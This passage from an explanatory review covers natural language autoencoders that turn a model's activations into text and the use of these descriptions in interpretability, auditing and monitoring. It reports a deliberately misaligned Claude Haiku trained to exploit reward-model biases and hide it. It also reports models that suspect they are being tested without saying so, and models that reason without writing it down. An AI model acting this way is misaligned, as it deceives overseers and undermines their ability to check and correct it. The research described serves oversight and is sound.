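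Qwen's mistakes provided another test of whether the verbaliser was solving the problems itself. If it were solving them correctly, its descriptions should contain the correct digit even when Qwen goes on to write a wrong one. For Qwen's 137 wrong digits, the descriptions matched the error 88 times and contained the correct digit once. This is evidence against the verbaliser doing its own arithmetic, but it is not conclusive, because the verbaliser began as a copy of Qwen and might make the same mistakes.

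A reply from Anthropic's interpretability researchers helps explain the failed edits. When they copied activations from other multiplication problems into the model at layer 20, the answer rarely changed. The effect grew over the next few layers and was complete by layer 24. So the descriptions come from a point before the answer is fixed, and they predict it well without showing how Qwen computes it. The substitute problems may just be text that leads the reconstructor to roughly the right activation. The researcher remained unsure how Qwen multiplies.

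### What the descriptions add to the text

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full prompt would probably do well on their quantitative tests, which they use only to compare autoencoders with one another. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) compared the descriptions directly with the text. (Mossing also worked on the original method.) They used 32 wordings to ask Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book or an essay writer's native language. Qwen saw either the text or descriptions of its own activations at 4 to 8 places in the text. It was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording.

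The stronger model Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so the text still contained the answers. In Xu and colleagues' terms, the descriptions made the information more usable for Qwen. It's less clear whether the activations already held a judgment that Qwen doesn't normally express, or whether the verbaliser inferred it from the clues it recovered.

Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether a description could reveal something that the text doesn't state. Qwen answered 31 multiple-choice questions, with a symbol marking the correct option in the first 30 and a wrong one in the last. When Qwen got the last question wrong, they removed the symbol to see whether it had caused the mistake. A second model had to determine from the description whether it had. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped. They suggest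 that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done under other conditions. They also cite a comparison in which several tools of this kind, including natural language autoencoders, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting the effect of editing a prompt.

The strongest result for the autoencoders comes from an audit of a deliberately misaligned version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model's training data included documents about a fictional Oxford study of biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. Further training taught it to exploit these biases and hide that it did so. An auditing agent with one of these autoencoders could discover this without access to the training data, whereas sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Some of the autoencoder's descriptions named the Oxford study in response to generic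 prompts.

What the verbaliser learned in training might explain this, though the prompts can't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues initialised the verbaliser from the misaligned model, so it had also learned about the study. This hardly matters to an auditor, since the target model has the knowledge either way, but it leaves open how much of that knowledge was in the activations. The secret-word test avoids this problem because the oracle had never learned the words.

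### Audits and monitoring

Anthropic uses the descriptions to look for things that a model doesn't write down, such as a suspicion that it is being tested. In ten of 16 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.6, descriptions from 50 random tokens revealed such a suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts. In seven of those ten, the model never expressed it in writing. The measure fell when the researchers made prompts more realistic and rose when they pushed the activations towards awareness of testing. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing only how artificial a prompt looks would respond the same way. They add that nobody has an independent record of hidden beliefs and goals against which to check the descriptions.

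Another limit is that the verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical for texts longer than roughly 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing instead described the average of many neighbouring activations. Averaging made secret words harder to recover, because they showed up mainly at one position. But it made invented facts easier to detect, as long as the average covered only the invented passage.

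With longer training, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became less useful for identifying a book's period or the technique behind a maths answer. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones made the descriptions more accurate, but doing so throughout training made them vague, so this reward was used only for the last 50 steps.

Demand for such tools is growing because newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, so its written reasoning is a less complete record for anyone monitoring it. Lindsey therefore considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that monitor a model's activations directly.
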